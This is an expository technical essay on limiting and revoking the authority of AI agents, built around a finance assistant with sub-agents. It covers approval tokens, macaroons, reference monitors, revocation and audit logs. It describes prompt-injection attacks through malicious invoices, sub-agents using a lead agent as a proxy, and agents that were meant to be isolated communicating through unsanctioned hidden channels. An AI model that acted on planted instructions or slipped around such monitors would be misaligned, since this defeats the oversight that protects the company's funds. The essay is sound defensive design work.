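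A depth limit controls only the grants that an agent requests from the monitor. An agent can also pass on authority by copying a credential. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares several ways of controlling access, including SPKI, in which a signed certificate carries the authority and its holder may give a copy to anyone. A lead agent could do the same with a bank password by pasting it into a hand-off. Taking away its ability to create sub-agents would not prevent this. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documentation describes separate tools for creating a sub-agent and sending it a message, and the messaging tool is enough to share a password.

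If a grant is tied to one holder's identity, a copy of it is useless to anyone else. Ibrahim and Li require every agent to have its own identity, separate from the user's, and want the authorization system to check each action against both that identity and the agent's inherited authority. This works only if the identities distinguish one agent from another. Miller and colleagues point out that access control lists, which record who may use each resource, in practice name broad categories such as user accounts rather than individual running programs. If the lead agent and its three sub-agents all run under the employee's account, all four pass the check.

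Requiring a person to approve each act leaves the authority with the lead agent but prevents the agent from using it alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* observes that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The company can therefore keep control of payments without choosing a weaker model.

When a payment needs several approvers, a false one has to get past all of them. Suppose each of two finance managers misses 10% of false payments. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false payments get past both. But if both read the same misleading summary, they may make the same mistakes, and the share that gets through could stay close to 10%. The second approver helps most when she looks at different evidence, such as the original order. Both also have to approve exactly the same payment, or an agent could show each of them a different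 version.

### Scoring which actions need approval

*Bounded Agents* uses a formula to decide which actions need a person's approval. Software outside the model calculates an impact score for each action a:

I(a) = w_ρ × ρ(a) + w_β × Bl(a) + w_σ × Se(a)

Here ρ(a) measures how hard the action is to reverse, Bl(a) how far its effects reach, and Se(a) how sensitive the data is. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the three weights determine how much each counts. If the score is above a threshold θ, the action needs approval.

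The table applies the formula to the finance assistant. The weights are 0.4 for irreversibility, 0.4 for reach and 0.2 for sensitivity, and the threshold is 0.5. These numbers and the values in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Irreversibility | Reach | Sensitivity | Score | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the draft batch | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | No |
| Issue a payment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Yes |
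| Change a supplier's bank details | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.38 | No |

The score for drafting is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the score for issuing a payment is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. The formula separates these two as the company would want, but it also lets an agent change a supplier's bank details without asking. That change is easy to reverse and affects only one supplier, so the values for both factors look low. The score leaves out the later payments that would go to the wrong account.

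In a weighted sum, low values can also offset a high one. Permanently deleting a file that contains nothing sensitive and matters to one person might have an irreversibility of 1, a reach of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0. Its score is 0.44, so the agent could delete the file without approval. The company should therefore list its reserved acts by name and require approval for them whatever their score. The formula can then sort the unlisted actions.

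Muruaga suggests three ways to set the weights and threshold. Experts can rank a set of actions by seriousness, and the company can then find weights that closely reproduce the ranking. A company with records of past incidents can estimate the weights from them. It can also try different thresholds and choose one that sends fewer than 15% of actions for approval while keeping the "false-autonomous rate" below 1%. Muruaga does not define this rate, but it is presumably the share of actions that run without approval when they should have had it. For payments, even 1% would be too high, which is another reason to list them by name.

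The company assigns one reach value to each type of action. A payment of €50 therefore has the same reach as one of €50,000 unless the company defines them as separate types. If it does, an agent could try to avoid approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The session's ceiling on irreversible effects limits this because it counts all irreversible actions together. In one of Muruaga's tests, the ceiling allowed two transfers and the software blocked the third.

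### A token for one payment

Under *Bounded Agents*, an action above the threshold runs only with an approval token, a single-use credential for one exact action. The token contains a hash of the action's type, target and parameters. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Muruaga uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

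In the finance assistant, approving a payment could work like this:

1. The lead agent proposes to pay Norvik Steel €4,800 for invoice 2217, to the account ending in 0931.
2. Ordinary software shows these details to the user, and she approves them.
3. The approval service hashes the details and issues a token containing the hash, the session and an expiry time. The token allows one use.
4. The lead agent presents the token with the payment. The monitor hashes the payment it is about to make and compares the result with the hash in the token.

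If the lead agent instead tries to pay €4,800 into an account ending in 7745, the monitor calculates a different hash and refuses. The agent cannot fix this by editing the token, because it cannot forge the approval service's credentials. Muruaga tested four ways of misusing a token, and the software blocked them all:

| Misuse | Finance example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Different parameters | Use the Norvik token for another account | The hashes differ |
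| Second use | Pay invoice 2217 twice | The token has no uses left |
| Late use | Pay after the approval has expired | The expiry time has passed |
| Another session | Use this week's token in next week's run | The session differs |

The software has to check and reduce the number of remaining uses in one step, for the same reason a shared budget counter needs a lock.

If the parameters of a token for a whole batch include only a batch number, an agent could add a payment after the user approves without changing the hash. The company can prevent this by including every supplier, account and amount in the hash, or by locking the draft before the user sees it. The software also has to create the user's display from the same details that it hashes. If the assistant wrote the display, it could show the user one payment and get a token for another.

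*Bounded Agents* checks the agent's identity and scope as well as the token, and an action has to pass every check. A batch drafter with a copy of the token still could not submit the payment, because its scope does not include payments.

Muruaga does not consider an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" equivalent to a software check if it appears only in the model's prompt, because the model can ignore it. However, according to *Bounded Agents*, the effectiveness of approval controls depends on how the company configures them. A token proves that someone approved a particular action, but the company still has to decide correctly which actions need approval.

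### Using a power at another agent's request

An agent that is not allowed to pass on a power can still use it for another agent. This is the proxy problem. Suppose the lead agent can submit payments without approval for each one but is not allowed to pass on that authority. The invoice reader reports that invoice 2217 is overdue and requests immediate payment, and the lead agent pays it. The lead agent has not created a grant or shared a credential, so the depth limit and the identity check have nothing to block. But the invoice reader has caused a payment almost as if it held the authority itself.

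Miller and colleagues describe a mechanism that works this way, though they use it to solve a different problem. In the systems they discuss, a capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a resource called Carol and be able to withdraw it later. She creates a pair of forwarders, small programs that relay messages, and gives Bob access to one of them. Bob can use it as if it were Carol, but he never has a capability for Carol itself. To end his access, Alice tells the forwarder she kept to stop relaying.

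A lead agent that does whatever its sub-agents ask is also a forwarder. A table of permissions would correctly show that only the lead agent can submit payments, but not that sub-agents can cause payments by asking it to. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticize earlier research for judging access control only by the arrangement of permissions, which they argue led to false claims that capability systems could not enforce certain policies. When authority is reserved, the same method can instead make the company's control over payments look tighter than it is.

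One remedy is to remove the connection between the agents. In the capability systems that Miller and colleagues favour, Alice can pass authority to Bob only if she already has access to him. A designer who distrusts Bob can isolate him by giving no one access to him. This would not work for the finance assistant, because the invoice reader has to report its results to the lead agent. The company could instead limit the report to fixed fields, as with the template for emails to suppliers.

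Most capability systems also separate messages that carry authority from those that carry data, so a program cannot hide a capability in a file for another program to pick up. This does not solve the proxy problem, because a program that lacks the authority to pay can still send a program that has it a request to pay, which is only data.

Miller and colleagues propose a better remedy for the confused deputy problem. In Hardy's case, the compiler used its own permission to write to a file that a customer had named. Miller and colleagues imagine a compiler that needs a specific key for each purpose. It would use its own key to record billing information and the customer's key to write the debugging output. A customer without a key to the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

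Separate keys help only if the program uses each one for its proper purpose. A program that tries every key until one works can still use its own authority to carry out a request that has none. The lead agent should therefore not have a general permission to pay that it could use when a sub-agent's request arrives without authority. With approval tokens, it has no such permission. Each token identifies a payment and authorizes it, and the invoice reader has no token to send.

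Identity binding alone does little about the proxy problem. It confirms that the lead agent submitted the payment, but not whether the invoice reader asked for it. It does stop the invoice reader from submitting payments directly, and it ensures that the records name the right agent.

Logging can help investigators learn who asked for a payment if the company records the messages between agents as well as their actions. The records in *Bounded Agents* include the acting agent, its scope, the action's parameters and the decision. With only this information, an investigator would see that the lead agent paid, but not that the invoice reader had asked it to.

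The software in *Bounded Agents* records each action before it runs and blocks the action if it cannot reach the log. Once recorded, a payment still goes through if the other checks allow it. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect a change or deletion in the middle. This does not reveal whether the newest records have been deleted, so Muruaga recommends both storing the latest hash elsewhere and using append-only storage.

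Requiring approval for each act stops the lead agent from paying merely because a sub-agent asked. However, the invoice reader can still influence what the user sees. If it extracts a false invoice and the batch drafter includes it, the user may approve the payment. Sub-agents can also still use the lead agent as a proxy for actions that need no approval. For example, a sub-agent that cannot email suppliers could ask the lead agent to do it.

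The authority for the payment must come from the user, not from another agent's request. The company can't enforce this by forbidding agents to act on each other's requests, because the finance assistant depends on those requests to divide its work. For example, the lead agent submits a batch that the batch drafter prepared.

### The rules that developers publish

When an action needs no approval, the lead agent has to judge whether to do what a sub-agent asks. Developers try to shape this judgment in training. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-purpose Claude models. Anthropic uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products.

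Anthropic applies the same roles when one instance of Claude directs others. The lead agent acts as an operator or user for its sub-agents, so they should give weight to its instructions. Anything the sub-agents send back is a "conversational input", like a search result or a document. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information, not as commands. If the invoice reader tells the lead agent to pay, the lead agent can consider why it received that message, but it does not have to obey. Claude also does not have to follow instructions from other agents that are not its principals, such as one negotiating for the other side.

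The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that if a user's message contains unverified text that supposedly comes from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving that text more trust than it would give the user. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request to be more cautious.

Together, these rules suggest that when a sub-agent reports "The user has approved the batch," the lead agent should treat the report as evidence that the user may have approved it, not as the approval itself. The lead agent can check with the user. A message that the user wants to stop the run needs less proof, because stopping is the more cautious choice.

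The same two rules give less protection when an approval is passed down the chain. If the lead agent tells the batch drafter that the user has approved a payment, the drafter has some reason to trust the message because it comes from its own principal, even if the lead agent has misunderstood or been deceived. An approval token avoids this problem because its validity does not depend on who delivers it.

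Anthropic also allows an operator to give users as much control over Claude's behaviour as the operator has, but no more. This resembles attenuation, but it concerns whose instructions Claude follows, rather than which files a sub-agent can open. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous in systems with several agents and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

OpenAI's rules also rank instructions by their source. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI, describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction a level of authority and determines which one applies when they conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, describes five levels, with the model ignoring untrusted data by default. If a sub-agent's report counts as untrusted data, a payment request in it has no authority.

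OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes. A lead agent that follows these principles would have reason to give the invoice reader access to only the invoice folder, because wider access would let a mistake do more damage. But the lead agent has to reach that conclusion itself, whereas attenuation limits the access it can pass on regardless of what it concludes.

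### How well models follow the rules

The closest evidence in *Bounded Agents* comes from two tests of prompt injection, which measure whether models obey instructions from a source without authority. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a public competition reported in 2026, people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 frontier models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In TRAP, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether web agents can be persuaded to abandon their tasks, success rates ranged from 13% to 43% across six frontier models. The attacks and settings differed, so the higher rates do not show that the models in TRAP were more vulnerable.

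Even the lowest rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a criminal sends the finance assistant one malicious invoice a week, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.995⁵², or about 23%. If each invoice has an 8.5% chance, it is about 99%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the competition's results apply to invoices. Competition participants may also be more skilled than an ordinary fraudster, and newer models may resist attacks better.

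Neither test measures how a model treats a false report that the user has approved something. Such a report may be harder to resist than a hidden command because it comes from another agent with a legitimate role and fits the task. A model may also follow an instruction from its lead agent because it was trained to do so. A low rate of successful prompt injection would therefore not show that a model handles relayed approvals well.

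### Trained rules and outside checks

Training can prepare a model for cases that nobody listed. Suppose the company reserves payments, then adds a tool for issuing credit notes that can also refund customers. The monitor's list covers the payment tool but not the new one, so the monitor allows a refund. A model that has learned to leave decisions about the company's money to the user might notice that a refund also moves money and ask her first. The model can also consider why another agent requested an action, which a monitor cannot do if it sees only the proposed action.

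The same flexibility makes trained rules less dependable. An agent that can recognize a good reason for an exception can also be persuaded by a false one. Several agents running the same model may not provide independent checks, since an argument that misleads one may well mislead the others. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends.

*When Does Claude’s Constitution Count as Governance* argues that published values, training and observed behaviour can be evidence that a developer influences its model, but do not by themselves establish operational control. Ibrahim and Li similarly argue that instructions in a prompt cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They prefer fixed policies that the surrounding system enforces.

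Anthropic's reasoning about rules also supports a strict rule for reserved acts. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation, but it considers clear rules most useful when errors would be severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to supplier payments, because a false payment may be impossible to recover, models sometimes obey planted instructions, and a fraudster has reason to keep trying.

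The company should therefore use an outside check for every reserved act it can name, and rely on training for requests and tools that its policy does not cover. A model's judgment should be able to stop an action that the monitor would allow, but never authorize one that the monitor would block. For example, the lead agent can hold an approved payment that seems suspicious and ask the user about it, but it must wait for a token before making an unapproved payment, even if it is convinced the payment is legitimate.

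The company can also use this arrangement to improve its policy. When the model stops to ask the user before issuing a refund, someone in finance can add the new refund tool to the list of reserved acts. After that, a refund needs a token even if a later message persuades the model that it doesn't.

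## Carrying, checking and revoking a grant

A rule that refunds require a token works only if a program checks for the token before the refund tool runs. This program, the reference monitor, must check every tool call. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper calls this requirement complete mediation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies it to agents by treating each tool call as a separate decision, so a broad credential from the start of a session does not authorize every later call.

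### The path of one tool call

Suppose the order matcher wants to open purchase order 5512.

1. The order matcher proposes the call and presents its grant, or a token that identifies the grant.
2. The monitor establishes which agent sent the call and finds the grant. It relies on the agent's credentials for this, because an agent can write anything about itself.
3. The monitor checks that the grant is genuine and active, that it belongs to this agent, and that it covers reading this order.
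4. The monitor records its decision and the reason.
5. If the call passed, the monitor runs it and returns the order. Otherwise it refuses and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative.

If the monitor ran the call before writing the record and then crashed, the company would have an action that no log explains.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, divide this work between two programs. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token for the proposed call, and a gateway checks the token just before the tool runs. The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

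- AgentCap has not locked the agent out.
- The company's catalogue contains the tool.
- Sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
- The purpose the agent states is on the tool's list of permitted purposes.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

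In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

The condition on sensitive inputs would help the finance assistant most. AgentCap tracks which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came only from text that outsiders could have written. If a bank account appears only in an invoice, the policy engine blocks the payment. It allows the payment if the account is also in supplier records that the company has marked as trusted. A new supplier's first invoice would fail this check until someone in finance added the account to those records.

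A refusal also affects the agent's later calls. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal action multiplies it by 0.7. Three in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses the authority to change anything, and after the third it loses all its authority. Recovery is slow because each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for sending money, so a single refused call would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An outsider able to provoke a few refusals with a planted instruction could therefore stop the payment run, although no money would be lost.

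Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two of the benchmarks that Muruaga used, with live models choosing the actions.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
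| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and did not change them after seeing the results. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only needed the model to write something misleading in its answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others used an input the policy did not protect or a source it had not labelled.

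### Why the check belongs at the moment of action

A grant that was right when the company issued it can be wrong by the time an agent uses it. Suppose the user starts the weekly run at 9:00, and at 10:00 the finance manager freezes all payments to Norvik Steel because of a dispute. At 10:30 the lead agent submits a batch that includes Norvik. A check at 9:00 would have allowed the payment to Norvik, so the system has to check the current state of the grant at 10:30 to stop it.

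Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, argues that delegated authority fails when it is used rather than when it is granted. The paper is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. It treats the problem as a version of a familiar software flaw, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. People make this mistake less often because a clerk who hears about a dispute stops paying, while an agent continues until something stops it.

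A credential can also remain valid after its purpose has ended, which Bucci calls ghost execution. For example, the assistant's grant may still be valid after the user has paid the invoices by hand. Automatic renewal makes this worse if the software doesn't check whether anyone still wants the work done.

When the monitor cannot check whether a grant is still active, for instance because the network is down, Bucci wants it to refuse by default. Bucci also wants designers to justify every exception, such as emergency access in a hospital. Refusing by default suits the finance assistant, because a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one.

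Bucci also wants the monitor to consider whether the person who made the grant can still direct or withdraw it. She may be ill, on leave or no longer with the company. The draft distinguishes five states, from fully available to permanently incapacitated, and would pass authority to a named substitute when she cannot be reached. How software should determine a person's state, and who has the right to decide, remain open questions. A company can handle the simpler cases by linking the monitor to its staff records, so that grants from a departed employee stop working.

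Checking at the moment of action still leaves a small gap, because a withdrawal and a tool call can happen at almost the same time. Bucci accepts that nobody can eliminate this race.

### Macaroons

The monitor needs a reliable copy of the grant to check. It can look the grant up in its own database, or the agent can carry the grant in a capability token, an unforgeable credential. If agents carry their grants, a sub-agent might try to edit its token to remove a restriction.

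*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) solves this with a chain of signatures. A macaroon is a token that works like a web cookie but also contains a list of restrictions, called caveats. The signatures use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a message, and the code does not reveal the key.

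Suppose the company's document service gives the employee a macaroon for the finance files. She passes a narrower one to the lead agent, which passes an even narrower one to the invoice reader. K is a secret key that only the document service holds.

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder is invoices, orders or deliveries")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "folder is invoices")

| Holder | Restrictions in the macaroon | Signature |
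|---|---|---|
| Employee | None | s₀ |
| Lead agent | Invoices, orders or deliveries | s₁ |
| Invoice reader | Invoices, orders or deliveries; invoices | s₂ |

Each signature serves as the key for the next, so a holder can add a restriction using only the signature it already has. When the invoice reader asks for a file, the document service uses K to recalculate the chain from the identifier and the listed restrictions. It accepts the macaroon only if the result matches s₂, and then checks the request against every restriction.

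If the invoice reader deletes the last restriction from the list, the service calculates s₁. The invoice reader has only s₂ and cannot work backwards from it to s₁, so the signatures don't match. This protection fails if the lead agent sends its own macaroon along with the new one, because the invoice reader can then use the lead agent's.

The invoice reader cannot broaden its access by adding a restriction either. If it adds "folder is payroll", the macaroon becomes useless, because the service requires all the restrictions to hold and no folder satisfies both "invoices" and "payroll". Macaroons therefore remove the need to decide which of two scopes is narrower. However, nobody warns the lead agent when it adds conflicting restrictions, and it may find out only when the sub-agent fails.

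López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, formally defines security for macaroons and analyses several ways of building them. According to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs also showed that any encryption inside an HMAC-based macaroon must detect tampering.

A restriction can also require proof from a third party. The company could add "the approval service confirms this payment" to a payment macaroon. This third-party caveat contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the approval service and one for the bank connector, the program that sends payments to the bank. If the user has approved the payment, the approval service signs a second macaroon with that key. The lead agent's software ties the two macaroons together before sending them, so a dishonest recipient cannot reuse the confirmation elsewhere. The bank connector can verify the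 confirmation without contacting the approval service or learning who approved the payment.

Anyone who has a copy of a macaroon can use it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular machine or key. Agents can derive a new macaroon from it without permission, so nobody counts how many times they pass it on. An unrestricted macaroon is therefore a poor way to carry authority that the lead agent must not delegate.

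### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

The alternative is issuer-mediated exchange, in which a trusted service issues every token. The lead agent sends its token to the issuer and requests a narrower one for the invoice reader. The issuer checks that the token belongs to the lead agent and that the new grant is no wider than the old one, then issues a token in the invoice reader's name. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, provides a common format for such requests. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses this method in a broker, a program that issues tokens and checks tool calls.

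The issuer has to compare scopes, so it again faces all the difficulties of deciding which is narrower. But the company can now enforce rules about delegation itself through the issuer, which can count the hops, restrict a token to one agent, and refuse every request to pass on payment authority.

| | Macaroon | Issuer-mediated exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | A holder can narrow its token without contacting anyone | Every hand-off needs the issuer |
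| Privacy | No central service learns of a hand-off when it happens | The issuer learns who delegates what to whom |
| Revocation | Needs a short lifetime, a list at the service or a fresh proof | The issuer knows every token, but the monitor must still learn of the withdrawal |
| Single point of failure | A thief with the root key can forge macaroons for that service | If the issuer fails, delegation stops; if an attacker controls it, no token is reliable |

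Another weakness of macaroons is that only the service that made one can verify it, because verification needs the root key, and anyone with that key could also remove the restrictions. Public-key signatures avoid this by using one key to sign and another to verify. They used to be slow by comparison. Birgisson and colleagues measured 458 microseconds for an RSA signature, a common public-key method, and 2.8 for an HMAC. Speed is a weak objection now that an agent may spend several seconds on a model call before each action. Madden (2024) gives a different reason for caution about macaroons, their lack of a formal standard.

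Exchange is probably the better choice for the finance assistant. All its agents work for one company, which will want a record of each hand-off anyway, and the monitor has to be online for every payment. Macaroons make more sense when agents belong to different organizations or often lose their connection. They lose part of that advantage if each one needs fresh proof that nobody has revoked it, because the holder then has to contact another service.

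### From the last token back to the root

AgentCap combines features of both methods. An agent that delegates signs the new token itself, but the company's policy determines which types of agent may delegate to which. The new token must keep the same action and resource. Its number of calls and lifetime may not increase, and its remaining depth must fall.

In the table, the lead agent has given the order matcher permission to read purchase orders, and the order matcher has passed that permission to a helper. The numbers are invented.

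| Token | Holder | Signed by | Calls | Expires | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Lead agent | Policy engine | 40 | 10:30 | 2 |
| T1 | Order matcher | Lead agent | 20 | 10:20 | 1 |
| T2 | Helper | Order matcher | 10 | 10:15 | 0 |

When the helper asks to read an order, the check starts with its own token and works back:

1. T2 must carry the order matcher's signature, stay within the limits of T1 and still be active. AgentCap compares it with a copy of T1's limits from the moment of delegation.
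2. T1 must pass the same tests against T0, with the lead agent's signature.
3. T0 must be active and carry the policy engine's signature.

The gateway also checks that the helper is the agent presenting T2, that the token has not expired and has calls left, and that the request matches the action and resource the token allows.

If any step fails, the helper cannot read the order. The check must continue past the root, T0, because T0 can be valid even if someone has altered T2. AgentCap repeats the whole check for each call. Suresh and Gao measured a median time of about 151 microseconds for a three-level chain. In their controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

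Keeping the resource the same makes the comparison easy, but an agent cannot narrow a token from all purchase orders to one supplier's. A sub-agent restricted to that supplier's orders would need a separate token from the policy engine. The rule on calls also has the gap described earlier for budgets, since it does not limit the total number of calls several sub-agents make.

### How far a compromised sub-agent can reach

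Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything a model writes, and ask how much damage the agent can then do. They simulated a company with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. They then generated 2,000 random delegations and counted the actions available to a compromised sub-agent in each one.

The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions when all the agents shared one unrestricted credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. On a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and issuing a narrower token took 5.4. Running the broker on a separate machine would add the time for a network trip.

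The difference between 1.5 and 8,100 follows largely from the design of the test. The unrestricted credential covered every action by definition, and the broker's figure equals the size of the tasks the researchers generated. A larger simulated company would have increased the ratio without making the broker any better. The useful finding is that the sub-agent's reach depended only on its task, not on the size of the company. The test does not show how small a grant can be for a real task, and a hijacked sub-agent can still misuse the actions its task requires.

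The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use the child of a revoked token, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In a further test, as the researchers expected, an attacker who could present the sub-agent's identity as well as its stolen token was able to use the token. Tying a token to a holder therefore protects it only as well as the company protects the holder's identity.

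The environment was synthetic, with no live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related security product, and they have not released the broker's code, so others cannot easily repeat the measurements. Their conclusion about speed is still plausible, because AgentCap and the monitor from Tran-Truong and colleagues also decide in far less than a millisecond.

### Expiry and cascading revocation

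The simplest way to end a grant is to give it an expiry time. If a monitor accepts tokens without checking for revocation, a stolen token works until it expires, so a 30-second lifetime limits its misuse to 30 seconds. But a sub-agent that needs an hour to match invoices would have to renew such a token about 120 times, and each renewal is useful only if the issuer checks that the job is still wanted. Bucci treats expiry as a practical way to limit damage, and argues that authority should end as soon as its justification does.

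Revoking a grant ends it early and should also disable every grant below it. A monitor that checks the whole chain does this without having to find the lower grants. If the company revokes T1 in the earlier example, the helper's next call fails even though nobody has changed T2. Similarly, if the document service deletes a macaroon's root key, every macaroon derived from that key stops working. Withdrawing only the invoice reader's macaroon is harder, and the company has to plan for it with an expiry time or a required proof.

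Cascading revocation is harder when a sub-agent works for more than one agent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent that receives authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Suppose the company's invoice reader also serves an audit assistant. If the user cancels the payment run, disabling the invoice reader would interrupt the audit, but leaving it enabled could let work from the cancelled run continue under the audit's authority.

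In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) handle revocation by recording every minimal set of root grants that can authorize a piece of work, along with the set the work currently relies on.

| Sets that authorize the work | If someone revokes the payment grant |
|---|---|
| {payment} | The work stops |
| {payment}, {audit} | The work may continue under the audit grant |
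| {payment, audit} | The work stops, because it needs both grants |

In the second row, the work continues only after the system makes a new authorization decision and replaces the old set with the new one in a single step. The operation must stay exactly the same, so that an agent cannot use the change to substitute a different operation.

### Work that is already in a queue

Suppose the lead agent has sent an approved batch to the bank connector, which will pay it at 18:00. At 16:00 the user discovers a false invoice and cancels the run. The lead agent confirms the cancellation, the monitor revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits. The payment still goes out at 18:00, because the connector has already accepted the batch and doesn't check again before paying.

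Zhu and Wang prove that their method prevents this under stated assumptions. It has three parts:

1. **A cut.** The system permanently records that the root grant is over. From then on, no agent can create or widen a grant under it.
2. **A fence.** Every program that can cause an outside effect, such as the bank connector, begins to refuse actions that rely on the old grant. The check takes place at the last moment before the action can no longer be stopped.
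3. **An account of what remains.** Each program lists the actions it accepted before its fence was in place, and the system matches every message that one program sent with what happened to it at the other end.

The last part is necessary because two programs can both be idle while a message travels between them. For example, the lead agent's outbox and the connector's inbox may both be empty when the lead agent has just sent a batch that has not yet arrived.

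The system then reports that the old grant can still cause actions, that it cannot, or that the answer is unknown. It never changes "unknown" to "cannot" just because a long time has passed. If the bank's software provides no way to query or block a payment, the answer stays unknown, and someone has to telephone the bank.

Zhu and Wang tested several ways of stopping with an action that was already scheduled:

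| Control | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation request only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused |
| Restart after an interruption | 1 | Refused |
| Outdated process still running | 1 | Refused |

These runs were part of a suite with 17 expected outcomes, all of which occurred. The suite used no real outside services, so it shows that the method works as designed, not that banks or software vendors would support it. The method also can't reverse completed actions. If the connector pays a supplier between the cut and the fence, the payment stands, but the user can see it in the account and try to recover the money.

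### What a log can and cannot prove

When something goes wrong despite these checks, the company needs to know which grant allowed it. Bucci warns that records of permissions and records of actions are often kept in separate systems with nothing linking them. In one deployment the draft describes, the software signed the permission and the request separately, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The developers fixed this with one signature that covered both.

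AgentCap makes each decision and logs it in the same piece of code. It then puts the log entry's number in the token before signing it, so an investigator can trace a token to the decision behind it. AgentCap also logs refusals, which can reveal an agent probing for a gap in the policy.

The hash chain described earlier makes a log tamper-evident, which means that some changes leave a trace. It reveals only the first of these problems:

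| Problem | Does the hash chain reveal it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an old record and nothing else | Yes | The chain itself |
| Someone deletes the newest records | No | A copy of the latest hash, stored elsewhere |
| Someone changes a record and recalculates all later hashes | No | A copy of the latest hash, stored elsewhere |
| The monitor writes a false record | No | Independent evidence, such as a bank statement |
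| An action never passes through the monitor | No | Independent evidence |

Zhu and Wang tested a related weakness by making 44 false versions of their records and recalculating the hashes so that each version was consistent. A separate program that checked whether the recorded events made sense rejected all 44. Such a program can detect a payment that came after the fence that should have blocked it, but it would not detect a plausible false record, such as an invented approval at a reasonable time.

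The finance department can check the monitor's log against the bank statement, an independent record it already has. Every payment on the statement should match one decision in the log, and an unmatched payment means that something either bypassed the monitor or changed the log. Actions that only read data don't appear on the statement, so the company would need the document service's access logs to check those.

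### Channels outside the monitor

All these guarantees, like DelegateGuard's, cover only actions that pass through the monitor. Zhu and Wang therefore require a list of every program through which an old grant could still have an effect. Such a list is easy to get wrong, because agents can use ordinary tools in ways that nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They did so through a shared service they had permission to use for another purpose.

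The finance assistant's internal workspace could become a channel of this kind. If the company blocks direct messages between the invoice reader and the batch drafter, either can still leave text for the other in a file name or a comment. The monitor checks each write and allows it because both agents have permission to use the workspace. To close the channel, the company would have to give each sub-agent a separate folder and let only the lead agent read them all.

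A hidden message does not give the agent that receives it any new authority. In AgentCap, that agent still needs its own token to act on the message. A hidden route to the bank is much worse, because a payment through it needs no grant. The company should therefore first find every password, network connection and installed program that could move money, then look for places where agents can leave each other notes.

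## What agent frameworks, products and standards provide

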